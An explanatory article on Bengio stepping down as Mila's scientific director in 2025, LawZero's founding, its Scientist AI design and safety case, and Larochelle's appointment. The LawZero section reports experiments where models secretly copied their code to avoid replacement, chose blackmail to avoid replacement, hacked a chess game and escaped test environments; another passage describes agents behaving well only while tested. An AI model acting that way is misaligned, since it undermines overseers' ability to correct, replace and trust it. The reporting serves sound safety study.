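# Yoshua Bengio's Departure as Scientific Director of Mila and the Appointment of Hugo Larochelle, 2025

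## Mila, the post of scientific director, and Bengio's turn to AI safety before 2025

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research institute in Montreal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it and was its scientific director until 28 March 2025. He stepped down to spend more time on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including through loss of human control. In June, he launched LawZero (LoiZéro in French), a nonprofit for AI safety research. Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, served as Mila's interim scientific director. Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal, took over on 2 September 2025.

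### From a university laboratory to a shared institute

Mila began in 1993 as Bengio's research laboratory at the Université de Montréal. It took its present form in 2017 through a partnership between that university and McGill University, in close collaboration with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal. Mila became a nonprofit in 2018 and moved to new premises in Montreal's Mile-Ex neighbourhood in 2019. It also hosts professors from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure. These professors hold their chairs at the universities, as Bengio does at the Université de Montréal, so Mila's scientific director guides the work of researchers whom Mila usually does not employ.

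The 2017 change came with federal money. That year Canada's government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which supports Mila and two sister institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, leads the programme and awards the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which help universities recruit and keep leading researchers. The federal industry department, ISED, put C$125 million into the first phase, according to its *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. For the second phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, it lists C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget and C$174 million from the 2024 autumn statement. Only part of this national funding reaches Mila. A new federal AI strategy in June 2026 promised roughly 70 more chair appointments and C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, according to *National AI institutes get funding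 and talent boost from AI strategy* by the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit.

Quebec also pledged up to C$80 million to Mila over five years from 2018, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*, and added C$36 million on 27 February 2026. According to Mila (2026), the new grant was meant to strengthen university research in AI and to train and attract talent. Jean Boulet, then minister of the economy, also spoke of turning research findings into commercial innovations and skilled jobs.

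Mila had income of C$57.2 million and expenses of C$54.7 million in 2024–25, according to its annual report for that year, *Leading in a New Era*. The income included government grants, industry contracts and money from leasing space. The totals exclude about C$2.6 million that Mila spent on LawZero and recorded as a special project.

Counts of Mila's members vary by date and by who is included. Its leaders recalled in Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* that the institute had about 300 researchers when it became a nonprofit. In April 2024 Mila reported more than 1,000 people across its partner universities. The most exact figures date from the autumn of 2025, when Mila counted 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers, or 1,419 in total. This is consistent with the "more than 1,400" machine learning specialists that Mila still advertised on its home page in June 2026. However, Mila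 (2025) claimed over 1,500 specialised researchers in September 2025, and Mila's *Impact Reports* listed over 1,500 "members" in July 2026, a term that may include staff and associates. For professors and students alone, 1,400 is the safer figure.

### Who runs what

Mila divides its leadership between a scientist and a manager. The scientific director chairs the Scientific Council and, as Mila put it when appointing Larochelle, ensures "the strategic orientation of its research activities". Day to day, the director organises research with the associate scientific co-directors, the council, the professors, the executive team and the board, according to Mila's (2025) description of Charlin's interim job.

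Valérie Pisano has been Mila's president and chief executive since 21 May 2018. She came from Cirque du Soleil, where she was head of talent and responsible for about 3,500 employees and artists, and had earlier been a consultant at McKinsey. Pierre Boivin, the chairman of the board, said in Mila (2018) that the institute wanted someone like her because its mission extended beyond academic work to technology transfer and public dialogue, and because it was meant to drive Quebec's economic development. Bengio, who announced the appointment with Boivin, expected her to strengthen Mila as a research organisation and as a catalyst for industry. She still held the post on 8 October 2026, when Mila's *News and Announcements* reported an agreement with Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

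Much of Mila's management falls to her side. In July 2025, Mila's *Leadership Team* listed vice-presidents for academic affairs, talent, strategy, AI solutions, and policy and safety on the executive committee. But the scientific director had administrative work too. Bengio mentioned the post's "administrative obligations" when he left it, so science and management were less clearly divided in practice than the two titles suggest.

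A board of directors, chaired by McGill chancellor Boivin, oversees the institute. The other ten members listed in Mila's *Board of Directors* are six university leaders and four business executives, including the head of the insurer Intact. In the spring of 2024, Mila listed Pisano and Bengio as observers rather than members, so Bengio, Mila's founder, had authority over research but no seat as a director.

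### Bengio's standing in Montreal

Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. It trains networks with many layers of simple computing units to find patterns in data, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. In 2018 he shared the A.M. Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. One of his best-known papers, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let a translation network give more weight to the relevant words of the original at each step. Researchers later built large language models around this mechanism, called attention. According to Mila, in 2025 he became the first living scientist to pass a million citations on Google Scholar.

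Bengio's influence in Montreal came from his institutional roles and his teaching as well as his citations. While he was scientific director of Mila, he held the same post at IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI research and training, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile from those years. He trained many of the people who work in the sector, including Larochelle, and in the spring of 2025 he was still supervising dozens of master's and doctoral students. Mila grew out of his laboratory, and he was its scientific director for years after founding it. Pisano's appointment had given Mila a second leader, but it had not yet had to find a successor to Bengio as scientific director.

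Bengio was thinking about the social effects of AI well before 2023. He contributed to the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that the Université de Montréal launched in 2018. The declaration dealt with matters such as privacy, fairness and democratic control, and the possibility that AI might escape human control became his main subject only later.

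### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 25 July 2023, Bengio told a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that this leap in AI's abilities had surprised him and many of his colleagues, and had led them to revise their estimates of when machines might reach human-level intelligence. They had thought this was decades or even centuries away. Now he believed it could happen within a few years or decades. He found the shorter end of that range especially worrying, because neither the science of controlling such systems nor the law was likely to be ready.

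The argument rests mostly on the revised timetable. Someone who expects human-level AI in a century can leave its dangers to later researchers, but if he thinks it may arrive in ten years, and has spent his career on the methods that would produce it, he has a reason to change what he works on now. Bengio drew that conclusion and decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, a short biography that attributes the decision to private laboratories' rapid progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that performs as well as most people at most mental tasks). When he introduced his April 2025 TED talk on his website, he wrote that he had realised how dangerous the course of AI could be "for future generations". Both accounts date from after the event, and the second from after he had left the post.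 The Senate testimony was given closer to the time of the change and is consistent with both.

By the time he spoke in Washington, he had already signed two public warnings. The first, in March 2023, was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, in May, was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, also signed the second. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejected the warnings and still does. The three knew the technology equally well but differed in their forecasts about systems that did not yet exist and about whether engineers would learn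 to control them in time.

Bengio's research moved in the same direction, though not all at once. His Mila profile lists recent papers on sampling algorithms and drug design next to papers on the control of AI. Three of the latter show where his thinking was heading:

- *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* is a revised version of the Senate testimony. Bengio argued there for national regulation, international agreements and public money for safety research. He had in mind both people who misuse powerful systems and systems that slip from their makers' control.
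- *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, from October 2023, has Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its co-authors. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Bengio, Russell and three colleagues turned to AI that plans over long periods to reach a goal. A sufficiently capable system of this kind might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test was over. Since testing could then prove little, they proposed that governments keep developers from building such systems at all.

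The third paper is the most relevant to what Bengio did next. If the danger lies in machines that pursue goals, one answer is to build capable machines without goals. This became the research programme of LawZero, which would need staff, funding and someone to run it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's largest public task in these years was chairing a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Countries at the United Kingdom's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park backed the review in November 2023, and the British government asked him to lead it. It roughly followed the model of the UN's climate panel, with experts setting out what researchers know and where they disagree, without recommending particular policies. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and the full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025.

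About 100 experts wrote the full report. According to Mila's summary, they described systems that could already write sophisticated code, find weaknesses in computer security and act as autonomous agents. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs, threats to privacy and environmental damage. They listed loss of human control, the danger that had changed Bengio's own plans, under malfunctions and recorded wide disagreement about how likely it was. Chairing the report was a very large amount of work and did not make Bengio's personal view an official finding, but it meant that ministers would listen to him.

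In their annual report for 2024–25, Mila's leaders counted the chairmanship among the institute's own achievements and reported nearly C$2 million in donations over the year to support Bengio's work on AI safety and public policy. Bengio described that work as competing with the post for his time, and Mila's support for it makes it unlikely that he had to leave because the institute objected to his new subject.

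Bengio was still Founder and Scientific Director on 13 November 2024, a year and a half after his first public warnings, when he, Pisano and Boivin signed the foreword to that year's annual report, according to Mila's *Rising to the occasion* (2024). He still held the post when the full safety report came out in January 2025, and gave it up two months later.

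## Bengio gives up the post in March 2025 and launches LawZero in June

Mila announced the change on 28 March 2025, and it took effect the same day. Bengio became Founder and Scientific Advisor, a post the institute created for him within its leadership. Laurent Charlin became interim scientific director, and the search for a permanent one began. Mila said the change would give Bengio more time for his research on AI safety and his international work on AI governance.

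Bengio said in the release that in recent months he had taken up new lines of safety research that demanded a great deal of his time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the directorship. He added that he remained "deeply rooted and active at Mila". A founder leaving on bad terms might well say the same in a joint press release, so these statements alone are weak evidence that he left on good terms.

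Bengio remained a core academic member of Mila and kept his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, his professorship at the Université de Montréal and his students there. He also kept a seat on the Scientific Council, which he had chaired, so he was willing to serve as an ordinary member under whoever succeeded him.

The board had had time to prepare, and by 28 March one committee had already recommended Charlin as interim director. The board had also asked a second committee, of seven members, to find a permanent director. That committee was to consider Mila's own professors first and look outside only if necessary.

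Charlin had taught in the decision sciences department of HEC Montréal and sat on Mila's Scientific Council since 2017, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025). His fields include deep learning, Bayesian statistics and recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. He said that he had been with Mila since its creation and wanted to work "in a rallying manner". His task was to keep the institute's research organised until a permanent director arrived, which took five months.

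### The same change at IVADO

Bengio also gave up the scientific directorship of IVADO, the Montreal consortium, that week. IVADO announced on 25 March that he would become its special advisor and founding scientific director. Aaron Courville, a machine learning researcher who had been IVADO's scientific advisor since 2022, took over as interim scientific director. *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (IVADO, 2025) explained that the change would give Bengio more time for his safety research and international policy work, in almost the same words Mila used three days later.

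He also stayed on IVADO's scientific and international committees and remained co-leader of its research group on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He was helping to organise a series of events there on large language models. Unlike Mila, IVADO filled the vacancy through an open call for applications, which closed on 11 April.

Bengio resigned from his posts at Mila and IVADO within days of each other, which suggests that he wanted to free up time. He would have had little reason to leave IVADO if he had resigned from Mila over something particular to that institute, such as a disagreement with Pisano or the board.

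Neither Mila nor IVADO mentioned LawZero in its announcement or said that Bengio was making room for a new organisation. The research itself was already public. Bengio and twelve co-authors had published their plan for a safer kind of AI in February, and all but one of the thirteen listed Mila as an affiliation, so an attentive reader in March could have identified the "new avenues of research".

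### The launch of LawZero

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June, less than ten weeks after leaving the directorship. It already had more than 15 researchers, and several donors had funded what LawZero (2025) called its incubation phase. Assembling such a team and raising the money take time, so he was very probably planning the organisation when he resigned.

LawZero's stated reason for existing is evidence that the most advanced AI models are developing dangerous behaviour, including deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, gave examples:

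- In one experiment, a model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly copied its own code into the system where the new version would run.
- Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.
- A model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win.

Researchers had set up these situations to see what the models would do. The examples show what such systems can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. In November 2026, *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable essay by Jonathan Barry in the Canadian publication Be Giant, cited more recent cases of models that had escaped their test environments and hacked into other organisations.

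Bengio set up LawZero as a nonprofit to protect its work from market and government pressures, which the organization said could compromise safety. The donors named at the launch were the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2023.

LawZero did not disclose its funding total in its launch release. The usual figure of US$30 million comes from press reports such as The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025). Barry's essay gives $40 million without specifying the currency. US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time, so both figures probably refer to the same funding. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, which brought the total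 to more than US$35 million, according to LawZero (2025).

Bengio started as LawZero's president and scientific director within ten weeks of giving up two other scientific directorships. On 19 June LawZero named Sam Ramadori, the former head of the Montreal company BrainBox AI, as co-president and executive director (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*). This gave Bengio help with the management, an arrangement similar to his division of work with Pisano at Mila, although LawZero was far smaller and all of its research was on his own subject.

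Mila incubated LawZero and then became its "operating partner", a term LawZero used in June and August without explaining it. Mila recorded spending roughly C$2.6 million on LawZero in 2024–25, which suggests that the partnership involved substantial practical support.

### Scientist AI

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the design in the February paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They trace the danger in current systems to two training methods. In the first, a model learns to imitate what people write and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns to do whatever earns a reward, but developers have no way to write a reward that captures exactly what they want. Avoiding shutdown and gaining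 power also help a system achieve almost any goal. They think the greatest danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the capacity to act in the world to reach goals, so they propose building systems that have the ability but not the agency.

Scientist AI consists of a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, so it can express uncertainty. If someone asks whether a drug is safe, a model trained by imitation tends to produce what a person would write. Scientist AI would treat each published opinion as evidence of what its author said, then estimate which facts best explain all the opinions and measurements. Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

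Scientist AI is meant to help scientists with their research, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build still more capable AI safely. LawZero plans to start with checking agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the software around it would block the action if that probability were above a set limit.

A forecast can change events, for example, when a predicted election result influences voters. To guard against this, the designers can ask for a prediction about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. In current systems, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that deception and misalignment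 tend to get worse with more computing power.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, said the biggest practical objection until recently was that people want agents. A company that can buy a system to do a job has little reason to prefer one that only answers questions about it. Bengio replies that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. He had already named safe agents as a further aim when he launched LawZero.

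In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors warned that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and feeding it the results of each step. They proposed relying on technical guardrails, security measures and law to prevent this. LawZero now wants to build agents from the predictor itself, with safeguards around them. The mathematical argument that LawZero published in 2026 does not settle whether those safeguards would hold.

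### How Mila joined the two events

Mila did not mention LawZero in March, and Bengio did not mention his departure from the directorship when he introduced LawZero in June. Mila later connected the two in its 2024–25 impact report, saying that stepping down let Bengio concentrate on AI safety research and global policy, a commitment "already demonstrated" by his work with LawZero.

The wording presents LawZero as a sign of Bengio's commitment, without stating that he resigned to found it. But the resignation, the public research plan and the speed of the launch suggest that LawZero was a large part of why he needed the time. The other part was his policy work, which Mila had also cited in March.

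Elsewhere in the report, Mila's leaders claimed the new organisation as an achievement of the institute. They wrote of Mila "leading the launch of LawZero in Canada" and listed LawZero beside the International AI Safety Report as evidence of Mila's influence on AI governance. Mila depends on public money and donations, so it had good reason to present its founder's new venture as an extension of its own work. The claim also had a basis in fact, since Mila had housed the project and spent money on it. In June 2026, Mila welcomed Canada's new AI strategy and pointed out that the strategy highlighted LawZero, "incubated at Mila".

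### The safety case of July 2026

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because he now saw a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a mathematical version of the argument that the February 2025 paper had made without equations. Ten of its sixteen authors listed LawZero as an affiliation, and only three of those ten also listed Mila, so the research had largely moved to the new organisation.

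The paper examines how likely training is to produce hidden goals in the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI. The most important condition is that developers score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people act on its answers. If steering events cannot improve a predictor's score, training does not directly select for predictors that steer them.

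Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold. They then prove, under stated conditions, that

*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*.

When possible predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any predictor. C is the most by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

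They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and random mistakes are rarely that consistent. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors, although an accidental correlation could still favour them.

The inequality is proved, but Bengio and colleagues only argue that C and R are small, and the strength of the safety case depends on those arguments holding for a real system. The design is also incomplete. One essential step turns raw text into statements that separate facts from what people claim, and the paper lists requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

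Another possible objection is that a goal-seeking process could develop inside the predictor's network and give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the system's written reasoning or require coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They concede that the network might contain knowledge it cannot put into words, which would be harder to find.

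LawZero described the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The last gap, which LawZero is working on, is the most awkward because Bengio proposes building such agents in response to the complaint that the world wants agents.

### Public money from Canada and Germany

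Wiblin also recorded critics' second worry, that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Money would help, and in 2026 it began to come from governments. In February, Canada and Germany named LawZero's kind of research as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, later reported that Ottawa would back LawZero, though LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking.

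The amount became public on 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million from the two governments, but LawZero (2026) described a commitment of *up to* C$300 million. The full amount would be about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025 and more than five times Mila's income for 2024–25.

LawZero plans to use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the investment as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity and build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms". The governments therefore have interests beyond safety. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to resist government pressure, and it will now have to do so with two governments among its largest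 backers. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

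## The appointment of Hugo Larochelle and how the press explained the succession

Mila took five months to find a permanent scientific director. On 2 September 2025, it announced the appointment of Hugo Larochelle, who started the same day. He had done his doctorate under Bengio and had run Google's AI research lab in Montreal, so he had experience in both university and corporate research.

### The search

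In September Mila said that its board and its Scientific Council had appointed the seven members of the selection committee, so the researchers on the council had a say in who would chair the council. Bengio sat on the council, but Mila did not name the committee members or describe any role he had in the search.

In March, Mila had planned to consider its own faculty first and to recruit outside only if necessary. It did not say in September in which phase it had chosen Larochelle. He was then an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal, which usually means someone who supervises students there but has a main job elsewhere. The committee could have counted him as faculty because of that post, or equally as an outsider because he had worked in industry for most of the previous decade.

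Mila's French biography calls Larochelle a *professeur associé* at the Université de Montréal and McGill. In Quebec, this means adjunct professor, though English readers may mistake it for associate professor. An associate professor, such as Charlin at HEC Montréal, is a *professeur agrégé*.

### Larochelle's research

Larochelle and Bengio published several papers together on new ways of training deep networks, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. After his doctorate, Larochelle was a postdoctoral fellow under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. He thus trained with both Bengio and Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award.

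Mila credits him above all with helping to popularise autoregressive modelling with neural networks. An autoregressive model breaks something complicated, such as a sentence or an image, into a sequence of parts and predicts each part from the ones before it. The method relies on the chain rule of probability:

*p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)*

The left side is the probability of the whole sequence. Each factor on the right is the probability of one part, given all the earlier parts. Suppose a model gives "the" a 1 in 20 chance of opening a sentence, "cat" a 1 in 100 chance of following "the", and "sat" a 1 in 10 chance of following "the cat". The three words together have a 1 in 20,000 chance. To write something new, the model picks a first word according to these probabilities, then a second word that depends on the first, and so on.

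The factors are hard to calculate because a table of every possible beginning would be far too large. Larochelle worked on two designs that use a neural network instead. In the neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE), the calculations for different positions share parameters, so what the network learns about one position helps with the others. The masked autoencoder for distribution estimation (MADE) blocks some of the network's connections so that no prediction can depend on the part it is predicting or on anything after it. The network can then calculate all the factors in one pass. Most large language models today use the same chain of predictions, but with a different kind of network.

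Mila's French biography, *Hugo Larochelle*, also describes his work on denoising autoencoders. Researchers damage an example, for instance by blanking out part of a photograph, and train a network to restore the original. A network that can fill in a missing wheel has learned something about what cars look like without needing labeled photographs. In another project, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle studied how a model could perform a task without seeing any examples of it, which researchers now call zero-shot learning. Chatbot users depend on it whenever they describe a new task without showing how to do it.

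These descriptions come from Mila, his employer, but its main claim is fairly modest. Mila says he helped to popularise neural autoregressive models, not that he invented them.

### From Whetlab to Google

Larochelle founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup, with other University of Toronto alumni. Twitter bought it in 2015, and he worked briefly in Cortex, Twitter's machine learning division.

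Google hired Larochelle in November 2016 to lead a new Montreal group of Google Brain, its AI research division. In the same announcement, Google promised $4.5 million over three years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, as Mila was then called, partly for Bengio's research, according to Fortune (2016).

Google later merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, and Larochelle continued to lead the Montreal team's research. In recent years the team had concentrated on environmental work, such as estimating how much energy rooftop solar panels would produce and detecting wild birds from their chirps (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, The Logic). Researchers whom Larochelle led at Google had also worked on new learning techniques and on navigation for balloons that provided internet connections (Hemmadi, 2025,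 *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*).

Larochelle has continued his environmental work. Recent papers on his Mila profile describe a method for dividing birdsong into syllables without labelled recordings and another for outlining individual trees in drone photographs. He told BetaKit that he also looked forward to research on monitoring biodiversity with satellites. He and his wife, Angèle St-Pierre, have made several donations to the Université de Montréal and the Université de Sherbrooke, particularly for AI that helps the environment. He founded Techaide, a conference at which Montreal's technology community raises money for the anti-poverty charity Centraide.

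Larochelle is also scientific lead at the company Adaption Labs and advises two startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. Mila evidently lets its scientific director combine the post with other work. Bengio had found this too difficult, but he was trying to fit in a new research programme and international policy work as well as his professorship.

### What Bengio and Pisano said of him

Bengio called Larochelle "an exceptional researcher" whose peers recognised the quality and breadth of his work. He mentioned Larochelle's influence on open-source research and at large technology companies, and credited him with the "rigour, creativity and vision" that Mila's scientific ambitions required. Bengio added that they had worked together for more than 20 years and that he was delighted their collaboration would continue in a new form.

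Pisano put more weight on Larochelle's experience outside the university, noting that he had spent nearly ten years at some of the world's largest technology companies. She said he combined scientific excellence with "a nuanced understanding of major global technological issues" and was arriving at a pivotal moment, with Canada in a strategic position. She also described his vision as "deeply rooted here", perhaps to reassure readers in Quebec that he was a local scientist even though he came from Google.

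Neither of them mentioned AI safety, the subject Bengio had given up the post to work on. Both were praising a new colleague in a press release, so the omission is weak evidence of what they wanted from Larochelle, but it does suggest that Mila had not looked for someone just like Bengio. Bengio's support is also consistent with his claim in March that he was leaving on good terms. It is somewhat better evidence of good terms than the claim itself, because by September he was vouching for a particular person.

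### Why Bengio left, according to the press

Reporters who covered the appointment differed in how fully they explained the vacancy. Hemmadi was the most direct, writing that Bengio "stepped down in March to launch non-profit lab LawZero". The month is right, but the official explanations that Mila, HEC Montréal and IVADO gave in March all cited his safety research and international policy work, and none mentioned LawZero.

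Hemmadi was probably right about much of the motive, but he presented an inference as an established fact and left out the policy work.

The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, published when LawZero launched in June, also reported that Bengio wanted to leave the directorship to focus on the new organisation. Its agreement with Hemmadi adds little support for this explanation, because neither attributed it to Bengio or to anyone else who would have known.

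BetaKit was more cautious, writing that Bengio had moved to an advisory role and had "since founded" LawZero, which gives the order of events without claiming that one caused the other. Deschamps (2025), in *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director*, a short report for The Canadian Press, gave an account of the succession that agrees with the record but offered no reason for it. She wrote that Bengio had "transitioned to the scientific adviser role in March", which is close to Mila's own wording.

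Mila described the departure more plainly over time. In March it announced a "transition" in which Bengio "will now hold" a new position. In its 2024–25 impact report, Mila wrote that he had announced his decision to step down, and the French version uses *quitter son rôle* ("leave his role"). Both versions present the departure as Bengio's own decision, so Hemmadi's "stepped down" was a fair description, even though Mila had avoided the phrase in March.

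### Two wrong dates

The Decoder also reported in June that Bengio "plans to step down" from Mila. He had left on 28 March, more than nine weeks before he launched LawZero. The report wrongly implies that he started the new organisation while still directing Mila's research and only then prepared to leave. Charlin had by then been running research at the institute for more than two months.

BetaKit's September article contains a different mistake, dating the start of Charlin's interim directorship to May. Mila and HEC Montréal both announced his appointment on 28 March, and Mila stated that it took effect that day. A May start would shorten the interim period from about five months to four at most, and readers might think Mila had no scientific director in April. Nothing in the official record suggests such a gap, and neither outlet's error changes the basic explanation for Bengio's departure.

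### A contrast between two scientists

Several writers introduced Larochelle by comparing him with his former supervisor. Hemmadi placed Larochelle among the Canadians who "helped lay the foundations for modern AI", then noted that Bengio and Hinton, who had trained him, were now focused on severe risks to humanity. He then described Larochelle's work on solar panels and birds. In November he still called Larochelle "Yoshua Bengio's successor", which is reasonable shorthand, although Charlin had held the post between them.

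BetaKit contrasted Bengio and Larochelle more sharply. It described LawZero as Bengio's answer to autonomous AI agents, which he has called potentially "catastrophic" if developed irresponsibly. Larochelle told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought the technology was ready for wide use in business. He welcomed the federal government's interest in getting companies to adopt it and called AI "a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy".

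The two men differ in emphasis, but these statements conflict less than they seem to. Larochelle was talking about what businesses could do with existing technology, while Bengio's warnings mostly concern more capable systems that act on their own. Someone can favour business use of current AI and still fear those systems. Bengio himself wants scientists to use AI to speed up their research.

One recent paper on Larochelle's Mila profile, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, deals with language models that produce toxic text. Existing methods make such text less likely but leave traces of it in the model's internal representations, so an attacker can bring the behaviour back with a little further training. Larochelle and his co-authors instead pushed the representations of toxic continuations towards those of harmless ones. They found that their method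 withstood retraining attacks and attempts to trick the model better than earlier methods did.

Another paper, *BRIDGE*, estimates how long a task would take a person from how well AI models perform on it. The length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every six months, according to the paper, which matches earlier findings by the evaluation group METR. Rapid progress of this kind led Bengio to change his research in 2023. Larochelle has worked on controlling harmful behaviour and on forecasting how capable AI will become, but neither paper shows that he shares Bengio's view of the dangers.

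Reporters had more trouble describing LawZero. North Shore News' *Yoshua Bengio launches new AI non-profit focused on safer systems* reported on 3 June that the organisation would build non-agentic AI. McIntyre (2025) covered the same launch for The Logic under the headline *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*. BetaKit later called LawZero an institute "focused on agentic AI". Both phrases have some basis, since LawZero studies the dangers of agents and hopes eventually to build safe ones. But a reader who saw only those phrases could easily miss that Bengio's first project was a non-agentic system.

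The Decoder linked many of LawZero's backers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It reported critics' complaint that the movement focuses on dramatic long-term risks and neglects immediate problems such as bias. This complaint is partly answered by McIntyre's briefing, according to which the dangers LawZero hoped to reduce included algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse as well as loss of human control.

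### How French-language writers described the change

Bengio (2025) himself announced the new organisation in French, under the name LoiZéro. He opened by saying that he was launching a nonprofit for research on AI safety *afin de prioriser la sécurité*, "in order to prioritise safety".

World Press Freedom Canada, an organisation that defends journalists' freedom, described Mila in a bilingual article after Larochelle's appointment. The French passage says that AI might help solve some of the planet's most urgent problems but could also harm humanity if it became uncontrollable. It says Mila's researchers, "led by scientific director Hugo Larochelle", were trying to *maximiser les opportunités*, "maximise the opportunities". This associates Larochelle with the benefits of AI, much as BetaKit's interview does. The article does not portray the institute as indifferent to the risks, however,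 since it also mentions Mila's work with UNESCO on *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a call for regulation.

Bengio had been out of the directorship for almost 18 months when Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero in September 2026. Writing in French for the technology site MinuteTech, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that the two countries would give up to $300 million to LawZero, or LoiZéro in French, "the Montreal organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio". He called Scientist AI *l'IA-chercheuse*, "the researcher AI". Fortin included the words "up to", which several other accounts of the funding omitted, and correctly credited the organisation to Bengio rather than to Mila.

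Three days later, an article from the Quebec news outlet Noovo, *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026), identified Bengio as *fondateur et directeur scientifique* ("founder and scientific director") of Mila, although Larochelle had been scientific director for more than a year. Bengio's own website lists him as founder and scientific advisor of Mila, and co-president and scientific director of LawZero. Someone may well have attached his LawZero title to Mila. The caption to the article's main photograph calls him only the founder of Mila, which is correct.

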